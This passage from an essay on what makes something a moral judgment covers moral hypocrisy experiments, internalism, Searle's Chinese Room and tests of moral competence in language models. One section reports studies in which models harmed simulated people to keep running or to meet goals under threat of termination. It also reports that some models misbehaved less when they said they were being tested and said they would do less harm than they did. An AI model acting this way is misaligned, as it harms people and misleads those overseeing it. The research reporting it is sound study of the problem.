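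With these weights, reporting gains the clerk 4 points through the patient and loses her 2 through the colleague. Because γ is 0.5, the net gain of 2 is halved to 1, which is less than her personal loss of 5, so she keeps quiet. Without the bonus she would report. But if she cared about her colleague more than eight times as much as about the patient, she would keep quiet even with no bonus at stake, out of partiality to her friends rather than selfishness.

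Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mainly ask how children could acquire such weights from a few noisy examples of what adults do. Their simulated learner assumes that people in the same group hold similar weights, so it can learn something about everyone in the group from each choice it observes. It then sets its own weights according to two preferences. *External alignment* moves them towards the weights of the people it values. *Internal alignment* makes them fit its feelings about individuals, so someone who grows fond of one outsider may come to value outsiders generally. Internal alignment draws on Campbell and Kumar's work on consistency. The simulations show that a learner of this kind could pick up welfare weights from sparse data, but not that children actually learn this way.

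The model uses the same weights for decisions and judgments, so it can't describe the driver who knows he should leave a note but doesn't. To describe him, we would need a higher value of *a* for his judgment than for his decision.

### Moral hypocrisy

The best-known experiments on self-interest and moral self-assessment are by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues. They asked participants to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task could earn raffle tickets, while the other was dull and earned nothing. In the first of three versions reported in *In a Very Different Voice*, nobody mentioned morality. Of the 20 participants, 16 gave themselves the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was moral.

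In the second version, the instructions suggested flipping a coin, and 10 of 20 participants did. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have got the better task only about 1% of the time, so some of them almost certainly disregarded the result. In the third version, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were more likely to accept the assignment when it favoured them.

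Batson calls the motive *moral hypocrisy*, wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. He contrasts it with *moral integrity*, wanting to actually be moral. In *Moral masquerades*, he reports that the experiments produced considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little of integrity.

The first version is evidence about resolve, because most participants took the better task even though they didn't think doing so was moral. The coin results are more relevant to even-handedness. People who flipped the coin before taking the better task rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping. If they believed their own ratings, their interests had distorted their judgment.

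Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two kinds of self-deception. People might misperceive what they did as moral, or they might avoid comparing it with their moral standards. The first two studies suggested that avoiding the comparison was important. The clerk, for example, could keep believing that people should report errors without quite asking whether this is one of them. In a follow-up with the same main title, Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for two simpler explanations: that participants misreported the coin flip because they weren't thinking about social standards, or that the high moral ratings came from people who had won the flip honestly.

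Later evidence suggests that the hypocrites were not deceiving themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three studies with 256 people in total, in which participants agreed to let an apparently fair coin settle their payoffs only if they could fudge the result. Hypocrisy was also more common among people who valued conformity, which fits a wish to look good to others. On this reading, the people who flipped the coin judged themselves accurately but reported a more favorable judgment.

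These readings are hard to distinguish using self-ratings, because someone who has deceived himself and someone who is managing his image would give the same rating. A better test would change who benefits and keep everything else the same. The ventilator study came close to this, since imagining being either patient changed verdicts most among older participants.

### Whether a moral judgment has to motivate

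Suppose the clerk concludes that she ought to report and then feels no inclination to do it. According to motivational internalism, this is impossible. Bedke (2008), in *Moral judgment purposivism*, states the orthodox version of the view, on which a person's judgment that she ought to do something necessarily gives her at least some motivation to do it. That motivation need not be strong enough to make her act, so an internalist can accept that the clerk keeps the bonus, as long as she had some motivation to report.

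The standard counterexample to internalism is the *amoralist*, who acknowledges moral obligations but is completely unmoved by them. Nichols told people about a psychopath who agrees that hurting others is wrong, says he doesn't care, and hurts them. Most thought he really understood that it was wrong. Internalists often reply that an amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, meaning only what other people call wrong. Bedke allows that this might work for the lifelong amoralist, but thinks it is a desperate reply in the case of a normally decent person who, on one occasion, judges that she ought to do something and feels nothing. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also pose a problem for internalism. Bromwich, however, argues in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* that amoralists give us no reason even to modify internalism.

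On the opposite position, externalism, judgment and motivation are connected only contingently. Bedke looks for a position in between. Several philosophers had already suggested that moral judgments motivate *typically*, or in normal contexts. Bedke asks what has to be normal. If it were the individual's psychology, a lifelong amoralist could never make a moral judgment, and that seems wrong. So he looks at communities instead, using two imaginary ones.

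Bedke takes the example of the planet Alpha from Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele. People there evolved with a strong tendency to want to do whatever they morally ought to do. After a worldwide catastrophe, they all become listless. They still judge that they ought to do things, but nobody feels moved to do them. Gert and Mele think these people still make moral judgments, and Bedke expects many readers to agree.

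Bedke's own example is Amoralsville, where a dictator punishes roughly the behaviour we consider wrong, so people keep their contracts out of fear. They pick up our radio broadcasts and learn to use our moral words. Before long they can correctly say what anyone ought to do, and saying so becomes a fad, but these statements have never influenced what any of them does. Bedke thinks it intuitive that they are not making moral judgments.

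He explains the difference by history. Moral judgments evolved with the purpose of motivating people, and a state without that purpose isn't a moral judgment. Something can fail to fulfill its purpose and still have it, as a heart that has stopped is still *for* pumping blood, so an isolated amoralist can make moral judgments that don't motivate them. The people of Alpha, unlike the people of Amoralsville, have the history that gives their judgments this purpose.

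Bedke's view handles the cases neatly, but it fits awkwardly with a functional account based on causes and effects. It implies that a chance duplicate of the clerk would make no moral judgments, because she would have no evolutionary history, even though her states would have all the same causes and effects as the clerk's.

A functionalist can get most of what Bedke wants without the history. The roles only concern what a state *tends* to do, so someone can be in pain without wincing. On Alpha, listlessness is blocking a tendency that would return if the mood lifted, whereas in Amoralsville nothing is being blocked. A lifelong amoralist is harder to explain, because he may have no tendency to block either. The functionalist can borrow from Lewis's account of an imaginary madman whose pain has none of the usual causes and effects. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays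 the role of pain in people like him. Similarly, the amoralist would be making moral judgments because he is in the state that normally moves the rest of us. The drawback is that whether he judges at all then depends partly on other people.

### Beliefs that seem to move people

Even a tendency to motivate makes moral judgments hard to classify. Each of the following is plausible, and they don't fit together:

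1. Moral judgments are beliefs.
2. Moral judgments can move people by themselves.
3. Beliefs move people only when combined with a desire they already have.

The clerk's judgment that she ought to report the error looks like a belief, since it could be mistaken and she would drop it if she learned that somebody had already corrected the error. But it also seems to motivate her whatever else she wants, whereas the belief that a train leaves at six motivates only people who want to catch it. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. Externalists deny that these judgments motivate by themselves, and say that the clerk must already want to do what is right. Others reject the largely Humean claim that a belief motivates only people who have a relevant desire.

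For a functionalist, to call a state a belief or a desire is to describe its role. Roughly, beliefs change to fit the world, and desires lead people to change the world to fit them. A single state could do both. One objection is that on Alpha the push disappears and the rest remains, which suggests that there were always two states that usually occur together. But the parts of pain's role can separate too. Some patients given morphine say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, and we don't conclude that ordinary pain is two things.

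Another option is to distinguish spontaneous impressions that something is wrong, which might carry motivation with them, from considered moral judgments, which are ordinary beliefs that don't have to. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, is more sceptical, arguing that first-person moral judgments may not all motivate in the same way because they may not form one kind of state. He gives the ordinary example of student readers, who might accept Singer's argument about famine relief in a seminar and feel no urge to donate, then feel compelled to apologise to a friend for being late. If both are moral judgments, a tendency to motivate can only be a typical part of the functional role of moral judgment.

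### Morality as a check on selfishness

Several writers go further and say that the purpose of morality is to restrain selfishness. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Jonathan Haidt defines moral systems by their function, as sets of values, norms, institutions and evolved psychological mechanisms that together suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that ethics began as a remedy for "altruism failures". On his account, our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not reliably enough to live in them peacefully, and shared rules partly compensated for this.

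The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), describes two stages in the evolution of morality. First, early humans came to depend on partners to get food, and anyone who took all the spoils risked having no partner next time. Partners therefore learned to hold each other to standards that applied to whoever was doing the job. Later, as groups grew and competed, these standards became norms for every member.

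If one of these accounts is right, it explains why resisting self-interest belongs on a list of moral capacities, but it does not follow that every moral judgment must restrain someone. Courts exist partly to stop people settling disputes by force, but a judge who declares a contract void need not be thinking about violence, and her ruling is still a ruling if it starts a fight. Similarly, a woman who has nursed her mother for years makes a moral judgment if she concludes that she is entitled to a holiday, even though this favours her own interests. A historian who thinks that Caesar wronged the Gauls is also making a moral judgment, with nothing at stake.

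The accounts also set a low standard. A soldier who dies for an aggressive war has overcome self-interest about as completely as anyone can. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' terms, he gives himself almost no weight, his own side a great deal, and the enemy none. A morality that binds a group together may also make it crueller to outsiders. Resisting selfishness is therefore not enough unless the judge also considers everyone the act affects.

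### A judge with nothing to lose

Suppose the hospital replaces the clerk with software that has no bonus, career or wish to keep running. If the software reports the error, has it resisted self-interest?

A long philosophical tradition holds that being moral does not require inner struggle. Aristotle ranked the temperate person, who has no bad appetites, above the person who has them and resists them. Kant thought a perfectly good will would have no use for the word "ought", because nothing in it would pull against doing right. So it would be odd to deny that the software's verdict is a moral judgment merely because the software reached it without a struggle.

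Still, having no interests is different from being temperate. A temperate woman could want the last slice of cake but leave it because of other things she cares about. The software, like a thermostat, is unbiased by its interests only because it has none. A functional account needs to include the claim that the verdict would stay the same if the judge stood to gain from a different one. The only way to test this in software with nothing to gain is to give it a stake in the verdict.

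The software may also be partial without being selfish. If managers tell it to protect the hospital's safety rating, and every report lowers that rating, it has an incentive to overlook errors, much like the clerk's. The fourth capacity should probably cover this case too, because something other than the patient's welfare is distorting the verdict, and it hardly matters to him whether that is a bonus or a target.

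### Language models with something to protect

Several experiments have given language models a goal, or threatened their existence, in situations where achieving the goal or surviving conflicted with people's welfare. The results don't show that the models have interests, but they do show how the models act when a prompt supplies a substitute for interests. Their actions matter here because language models, like the residents of Amoralsville, learned their moral vocabulary from our output, and a model whose moral verdicts had no influence on its actions would be in much the same position as those residents.

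In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of the same model in a simulated 13-turn game. Each copy used one unit of power per turn and dropped out when it had none left. It could draw on a shared battery, receive power from the others, or tap a grid that supplied ten units at once. The prompt said that the grid powered hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden because it directly harmed humans.

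The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never touched the grid, even when power was scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 31.3 times per game on average when power was scarce, and 19.7 times when every copy already had enough to survive. In the second case, the copies harmed people for power they didn't need to survive, so they may simply have been treating a larger number as better. In the scarce condition, everyone could have survived by taking equal shares of the battery, but there was almost no cooperation. Mohammadi and Yavari report that the models that behaved ethically in this condition survived only about half the time, which is the closest these studies come to showing resolve.

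They also gave two of the worst-behaved models a simulated conscience. After a copy tapped the grid, its next prompt included a statement that it felt guilty. In the scarce condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of tapping the grid, adjusted for how long the copies lasted, fell from 69% to 15%. Mohammadi and Yavari consider this much more effective than including moral and emotional instructions in the prompt from the start. Their figures clearly support that in only one of six comparisons, unless the system also stored a memory of the guilt. When power was plentiful, the initial instructions worked better.

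*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design, in which a model acting as a manager chooses between an option that achieves its assigned goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. Many scenarios add a threat to the model, such as termination if it misses its target. In a control set, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Comparing the two sets gives a rough measure of how much the model's choices depend on whether the harm falls on people.

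| Model | Didn't choose the safe option when people would be harmed | Chose the goal when only objects would be harmed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 98% | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 97% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 97% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 85% | 41 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 13% | 44% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 13% | 9 |

The differences come from the unrounded scores, and the first column includes refusals to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 looks the safest, but it was nearly as reluctant to damage furniture as to hurt people. It may have been avoiding anything the scenario described as damage, in which case its record is little evidence of concern for people. Qwen3-8B pursued its goal almost regardless of harm to people or objects. GPT-4o distinguished people from objects far better than either, but still failed to protect people more than half the time.

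Simhi and colleagues report that when they asked the models directly about harm, the models' assessments agreed with human ones. They conclude that the models recognize harm but prioritize badly. All the models also became more cautious when the harmful option affected more people, so even the worst gave human welfare some weight. But a model can agree that an option is harmful without judging that it ought to avoid it, so these results don't yet establish a gap between the models' moral judgments and their conduct.

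Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closer to comparing what a model says with what it does, though only for one fairly old model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in each of which the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. They measured how important the model considered each goal and how severe it considered each harm by having it compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another. A simple rule, importance minus severity with a fitted weight on each, explained about 56% of the variation in its choices on conflicts not used to fit the weights. This rule is much like the clerk's formula, with an assigned goal in place of her bonus.

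When the model had to act just after picking the harmful answer, it carried out the harm 98% of the time, compared with 3% after picking refusal. So its stated choice almost completely determined what it did next, at least when it had only two actions available. The form of the response mattered much more when the researchers set 94 of the conflicts in fictional stories.

| What the model had to do | Did the harm | Refused | Neither |
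|---|---|---|---|
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Issue the action as a command to a tool | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Find the facts in a mailbox, then act | 2.8% | about 13% | 84% |

On the same stories, the model was far more willing to do the harm than to say that it would, so its statements alone would make it seem more restrained than it was. The low mailbox figure also overstates its restraint, because in most runs the model never reached a decision. Among the runs that reached one, roughly one in six was harmful.

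Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which models behaved harmfully at invented companies. A harmful choice in these simulations isn't always selfish, or even clearly wrong, since protecting a sufficiently important goal might justify a minor harm. The models may also have guessed that the scenarios weren't real. The paper reports that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments at that point, and newer models have since replaced all the ones in these experiments.

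None of the reported comparisons tests even-handedness directly, because the goal at stake is always the model's own. To test it, researchers could give a model three versions of the clerk's case, in which reporting the error threatens the model's own target, another system's target or a human clerk's bonus. They would ask for a verdict on each version, then give the model a chance to file the report itself. The model would lack even-handedness if it condemned the human clerk for not reporting the error but excused itself. If it condemned all three but still didn't file its own report, it would have the driver's problem of not acting on its judgment.

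## Telling moral judgment from its imitation

A model could condemn the silent clerk, report its own error even when that makes its target harder to reach, and still be imitating people who judge. On a functional account, giving the right answers doesn't show that a system has states with the right role. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle each imagined a system that gives perfect answers without understanding them. Block's example is a problem only for behaviourism, but Searle's is a problem for functionalism too.

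### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Block imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into that time. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. If someone described the clerk's case, it would print a condemnation of her silence, reasons for it and replies to objections. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

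Anyone who defines moral judgment by behaviour has to accept that this machine makes moral judgments, but a functionalist can deny this because the machine has the wrong inner workings. When a person learns that the patient isn't in pain after all, that one change of belief affects her verdict on the clerk, her worry about the patient and her opinion of the doctor. The machine has no belief to change, and its replies are separate entries whose only connection is that the same programmers wrote them.

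A common reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Even if moral cases differed in only 40 yes-or-no features, a complete table would need 2⁴⁰ entries, about 1.1 trillion, and real conversations vary far more than that. Block answered that a definition of intelligence has to cover possible machines as well as practical ones. He is right about definitions, but no real system can store an answer to every case, so success with many unfamiliar cases is some evidence that a system is doing something other than looking up answers.

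A system can pass tests of moral judgment by memorising only the cases that researchers use. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases. Many of those cases may be in the training data of newer models.

### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching and rearranging the characters, and sends back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker. If a question is about the clerk, he condemns her without knowing she exists. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing that this man doesn't do, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

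Functionalists can't dismiss this example the way they dismiss the lookup table. The rulebook can have as much internal structure as they like, including symbols for the patient's pain that affect the verdict in the right way, and the man still won't understand. The argument is therefore a problem for any functionalist who thinks running the right program is enough for a mind.

The *systems reply* is that the man is only one part of the system. The clerk understands pain even though none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that his brain would now support a second mind that understands Chinese, and that questions in English reach only the first. This response is coherent but assumes that the right organisation is enough for understanding,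 which is what Searle denies. Searle relies on our intuition about a man with a rulebook, who would need an absurdly long time to produce one answer.

The *robot reply* is to connect the room to cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for pain has some link to people in pain. Searle objected that a camera would only give the man more symbols. But the robot reply fits a functional account of the kind discussed here, because a state's functional role includes what typically causes it. Without a link to people in pain, the room's symbol might not have the right role.

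Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use an imaginary octopus to make a related point about language models, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues describe in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The octopus learns to predict the messages that two stranded people send each other, and eventually impersonates one of them. It is convincing until a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. But Freire and colleagues note that on some theories a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, and an octopus could learn those relations from the messages.

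Searle accepted that a program could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, but denied that the simulation would understand Chinese. On his view, consciousness depends on the brain's causal powers, which a simulation need not have. He has to explain which powers matter, and nobody yet knows how much of the brain's physical detail consciousness requires.

No behavioural test can answer Searle, because his argument allows for perfect behaviour. These tests can still help distinguish judgment from cruder imitation, such as repeating the usual verdict on cases that look similar.

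### Moral Turing tests

In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000. Because an interrogator might recognise the machine by its *better* answers, they suggested asking the interrogator which of the two was less moral.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to compare people's explanations of why acts were wrong with GPT-4's. The participants, who did not know that a machine had written any of the explanations, rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that one answer in each pair came from a computer, and the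 participants identified it more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass as a person, perhaps because its answers seemed too good.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Zhu and Lazar cite this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) as evidence that a model can rival an expert in *perceived* moral expertise.

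Both results are outdated as measures of what models can do, but the problem with the method remains. The raters judged pieces of text, and Block's machine could earn the same ratings. People also easily infer a mind from text. In the 1960s, users credited Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues point out that a better program could make this error more common, since longer and more consistent conversations strengthen the impression of a mind whether or not there is one.

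A convincing answer is weak evidence of moral judgment if a good imitator would be almost as likely to write one. Suppose, for illustration, that a real judge would write a convincing answer 95% of the time and a good imitator 90% of the time. A convincing answer would then multiply the odds that the system is judging by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Passing a test that real judges passed 90% of the time and imitators only 30% would multiply the odds by 3.

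### The facsimile problem and its tests

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan for better tests in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, they distinguish moral *performance* (producing appropriate answers) from moral *competence* (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). They describe three obstacles to testing for competence.

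The first is the *facsimile problem*. A model's good answer may reproduce something in its training text, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it does.

*Moral multidimensionality* is the difficulty that a moral verdict depends on many considerations at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent judge has to take account of details like the party and ignore irrelevant ones, such as whether the lie was told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

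The third obstacle is *pluralism*, because acceptable answers vary between cultures and professions. Freire and colleagues instead describe it as a model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. The two problems call for different evidence. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agreed with people when people agreed with one another, but failed to capture the range of opinion when people disagreed, and relied on a narrower set of values than people do. This is a serious fault in a model meant to represent a population, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks moral judgment, since one person doesn't reproduce the range of opinion in her country either.

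Haas and colleagues propose *adversarial* tests, which are designed to make an imitator fail. In their best-known example, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. The case resembles incest, and few texts discuss it. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports the researchers' view that a model that rejects the arrangement simply as incest is probably matching patterns. That seems right if incest is the model's only reason. But a model could object that a son may find it hard to refuse his father, so testers need to check which changes to the case would remove the objection.

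*Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, contrasts two versions of the case. In one, the father insists on sex with his son's wife and asks her to keep it secret. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. A judge should condemn the first much more strongly. But the versions differ in several ways, so the right verdicts wouldn't show whether the judge was responding to the secrecy, the pressure or the sex.

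*Confirmatory* tests look for signs of competence. For example, testers could ask a model to reason first under biomedical ethics and then under military rules of engagement, and check whether its verdicts change where they should. Testers should also vary the format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

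### Changing one fact at a time

The clerk's case can serve as a small test. Suppose a typing error has halved a patient's painkillers, he is in pain, and the clerk says nothing because she would lose her bonus. Testers then change one detail at a time.

| Change | What judgment predicts | What surface imitation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The patient asked for half the dose to stay awake for a visitor, and the clerk knows it | The model stops condemning her | The model still condemns her, because the pain, the silence and the bonus are all there |
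| The error happened on Thursday instead of Tuesday | No change | Usually no change, but sometimes a different verdict |
| "He is in pain" becomes "he has not slept and keeps gripping the bed rail" | The model still condemns her | The model condemns her less, because the familiar word has gone |

A model has to pass all three parts, because a system that condemned every clerk would pass the second and third. Even a model that passes all three might have learned from its training text that consent usually excuses people. Testers could make that explanation less likely by combining changes in ways nobody has written about, such as a patient who consented because someone lied to him about the dose.

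The test also depends on a moral assumption, since somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. The day of the week clearly isn't, but philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the patient is the clerk's brother.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports a large test of this type on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model acted as an agent in three invented jobs and could take or decline one action in each. In one job, it could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of her budget. In another, it could tell a prospective user of a financial service how the company handled data, although its instructions encouraged it to send a link instead. The third job involved a chemical leak that an engineer wanted to stop before the manager had given permission.

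The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, for example by raising the price of the upgrade from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They also wrote versions with an added fact that made one option better for everyone and clearly permitted. Each model went through 10,500 trials. The researchers combined four measures into an overall score:

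*C = (S × M × D × P)^¼*

S is the *stability* of the model's choices across wordings. M is *monotonicity*, which is high if the choices stay the same or move in one direction as the stakes rise. D is *decisiveness*, which is low if the model acts about half the time in the same situation. P measures how often the model picks the option that is better for everyone, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. Negative values of P count as 0.

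Rewording alone changed how often models acted, by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one change of more than 50 points, as we would expect if they were imitating moral judgment. But the models mostly responded to the stakes as someone making a moral judgment would, and M was below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the 99-point change, recommended the cheapest upgrade 96% of the time and the most expensive 2% of the time.

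Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability and say their results fit both. A model may have a stable underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy beneath the wording. The models could be judging unreliably if they have such a policy, but without one it is hard to see what their judgment would consist of.

The score alone can't identify moral judgment. On the chemical leak, Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00, and several smaller models did well by consistently doing what the engineer asked, however serious the leak. A short rule with a couple of exceptions could also score well. A model can also score well overall despite important failures. When the company's legal team warned that its documents contained errors and the user said he would rather read the policy online, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often insisted on giving the details anyway. Its P in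 that scenario was 0.43, which means it chose the better option about 72% of the time, but its overall score was 0.81. Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a floor, which is the right way to use them. They also measured what the models did, which may differ from what the models would say was right.

### Scoring the reasoning

A verdict contains very little information. With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, and in hard cases reasonable people may disagree about the answer. Yet all but one of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey evaluate verdicts, and 52 compare them with a reference standard such as the majority opinion of paid annotators. Only 33 ask for a justification. Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should score the quality of the reasoning and ask whether the verdict is reasonable and consistent with others, instead of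 whether it matches an answer key. They also want tests in which models must pick out the relevant facts from a mass of detail.

If their proposal yields a good scoring method, it could also help developers train better models, because recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it.

Scoring moral reasoning has proved difficult, though. *MoReBench*, a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, pairs moral dilemmas with lists of points that philosophers think a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models covered 68 to 72% of these points in ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models wrote essays. When they asked the models for checklists too, the models covered 84 to 89% of the points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's own rule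 that criteria should be general. Rewriting those checklists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than sceptics have claimed. They make a good case that the original scores were too low, but their results do little to rule out imitation. A well-read imitator should be good at listing considerations. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its checklists but only 54% in its essays. If the smallest models do nearly as well as the largest, the checklist task probably measures knowledge of what people tend to mention. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising those considerations into a sound argument is a different ability.

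Models can imitate reasons as well as verdicts. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Keenan Samway and colleagues that analysed the justifications more than 50 models gave in trolley problems. The models appealed more to duties and rules when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. So at least some of the later explanations probably do not describe what led to the answer. Testers can check a stated reason by removing the fact it cites from the case and seeing whether the verdict changes.

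### Evidence from inside a model

Looking inside Block's machine would easily expose it. Researchers can partly look inside language models, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, 2026) uses such research to distinguish three levels of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think of understanding as seeing connections.

*Conceptual* understanding means that a model has one internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. In the clerk's case, a groan, a note on a chart and the word "agony" might all activate the same feature. A model with *state-of-the-world* understanding also links such features to one another and tracks changes, so it stops representing the patient as in pain once a nurse has corrected the dose. *Principled* understanding means that the model has replaced memorised facts with a mechanism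 that generates them. Researchers have observed this in small networks learning clock arithmetic, which first memorised the sums in their training data and later developed a general method that also worked on new ones.

Research on the board game Othello provides good evidence of the second level. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed too, which shows that the model was using it.

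Evidence from inside a model can mislead if researchers don't test it by intervening on the model. Freire and colleagues stress that information researchers can read out of a model may play no part in its behaviour. Two models can also have similar internal patterns while responding to different properties of the text. Researchers can also mislabel features. In the 14-model study, features that seemed to be about morality turned out to respond to the word "morally".

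Beckmann and Queloz add that a model may handle the same task with several mechanisms at once, some general and some closer to memorisation. There might then be no single answer to whether it judges or imitates. It could use a general mechanism to judge the clerk's case but repeat a memorised verdict on the footbridge dilemma, which many articles discuss.

For a functionalist, this research could provide the most direct evidence of moral judgment, because it examines the inner organisation that defines the role. But nobody has yet found a moral equivalent of the clock arithmetic, which would be a mechanism that produces verdicts on lies, injuries and broken promises from the same few considerations. Finding one would not persuade Searle, because the rulebook in his room could contain the same mechanism.

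### Whether people would pass

In their slides, Moore and Gottlieb ask whether we could prove moral competence in humans if we held them to the standard we apply to language models. People would do badly on several of these tests. They react differently to the same outcome when it is described in lives lost rather than lives saved, and the order of two dilemmas affects their verdicts. Many would probably reject the sperm donation simply because it resembles incest.

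People's general principles don't predict their verdicts on particular cases very well either. A study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues, reported by MINT Lab, compared the values people endorsed in the abstract with their judgments of concrete acts. The values explained between 17 and 38% of the variation in the judgments. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old models, the figure was between 1 and 10%.

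Moral judgment can't require perfect consistency, since hardly anyone is perfectly consistent. The tests therefore have to measure degrees of consistency, and a model's score means little without a human score for comparison. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. These claims don't conflict, because the first is about how well the systems reason and the second is about whether relevant considerations produce their answers.

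We can fairly ask for more evidence that a model is judging than that a person is, because the model learned from an enormous quantity of human moral writing, which could also explain its good answers. We already know that other people have brains and upbringings like our own, so when someone gives a muddled verdict, we assume she is judging badly rather than not judging at all. This difference doesn't justify a stricter definition of judgment for models than for people.

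A direct comparison between people and models would also be hard to run. A person who read five versions of the chemical leak in a row would notice the repetition and try to be consistent, whereas a model can be given each version with no memory of the others. Researchers could give each person only one version, but that would show how much wording affects a group, not whether it changes any one person's mind. Libert and colleagues tested only models, so there is no human figure to compare with their 99-point change.

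## What the four capacities may leave out

The tests described so far cover only the four capacities, so they can't show whether a judge needs anything else. One way to find gaps is to compare this list with other writers' lists for moral machines, few of which are very similar.

### Other lists

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) has the shortest and least demanding list. It counts something as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, meaning that it changes state in response to its surroundings, can change state without any stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. A hospital pump would qualify if it responded to a patient's pulse, adjusted the dose on its own schedule and learned from experience. To assess the pump morally, we set a threshold on something we can observe, such as a dose of 10 milligrams an hour. The pump is good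 if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any of them does not.

Whether the pump qualifies also depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features we choose to consider. An engineer who can read the code may see one fixed rule for updating the dose, while a nurse sees a machine that learns. Floridi and Sanders set aside free will, mental states and responsibility. Their conditions require the ability to act, whereas a judge could have all four capacities and be unable to do anything. But the pump can't judge that an overdose is wrong. The conditions identify things that can do good or harm, a much larger group than things that make moral judgments.

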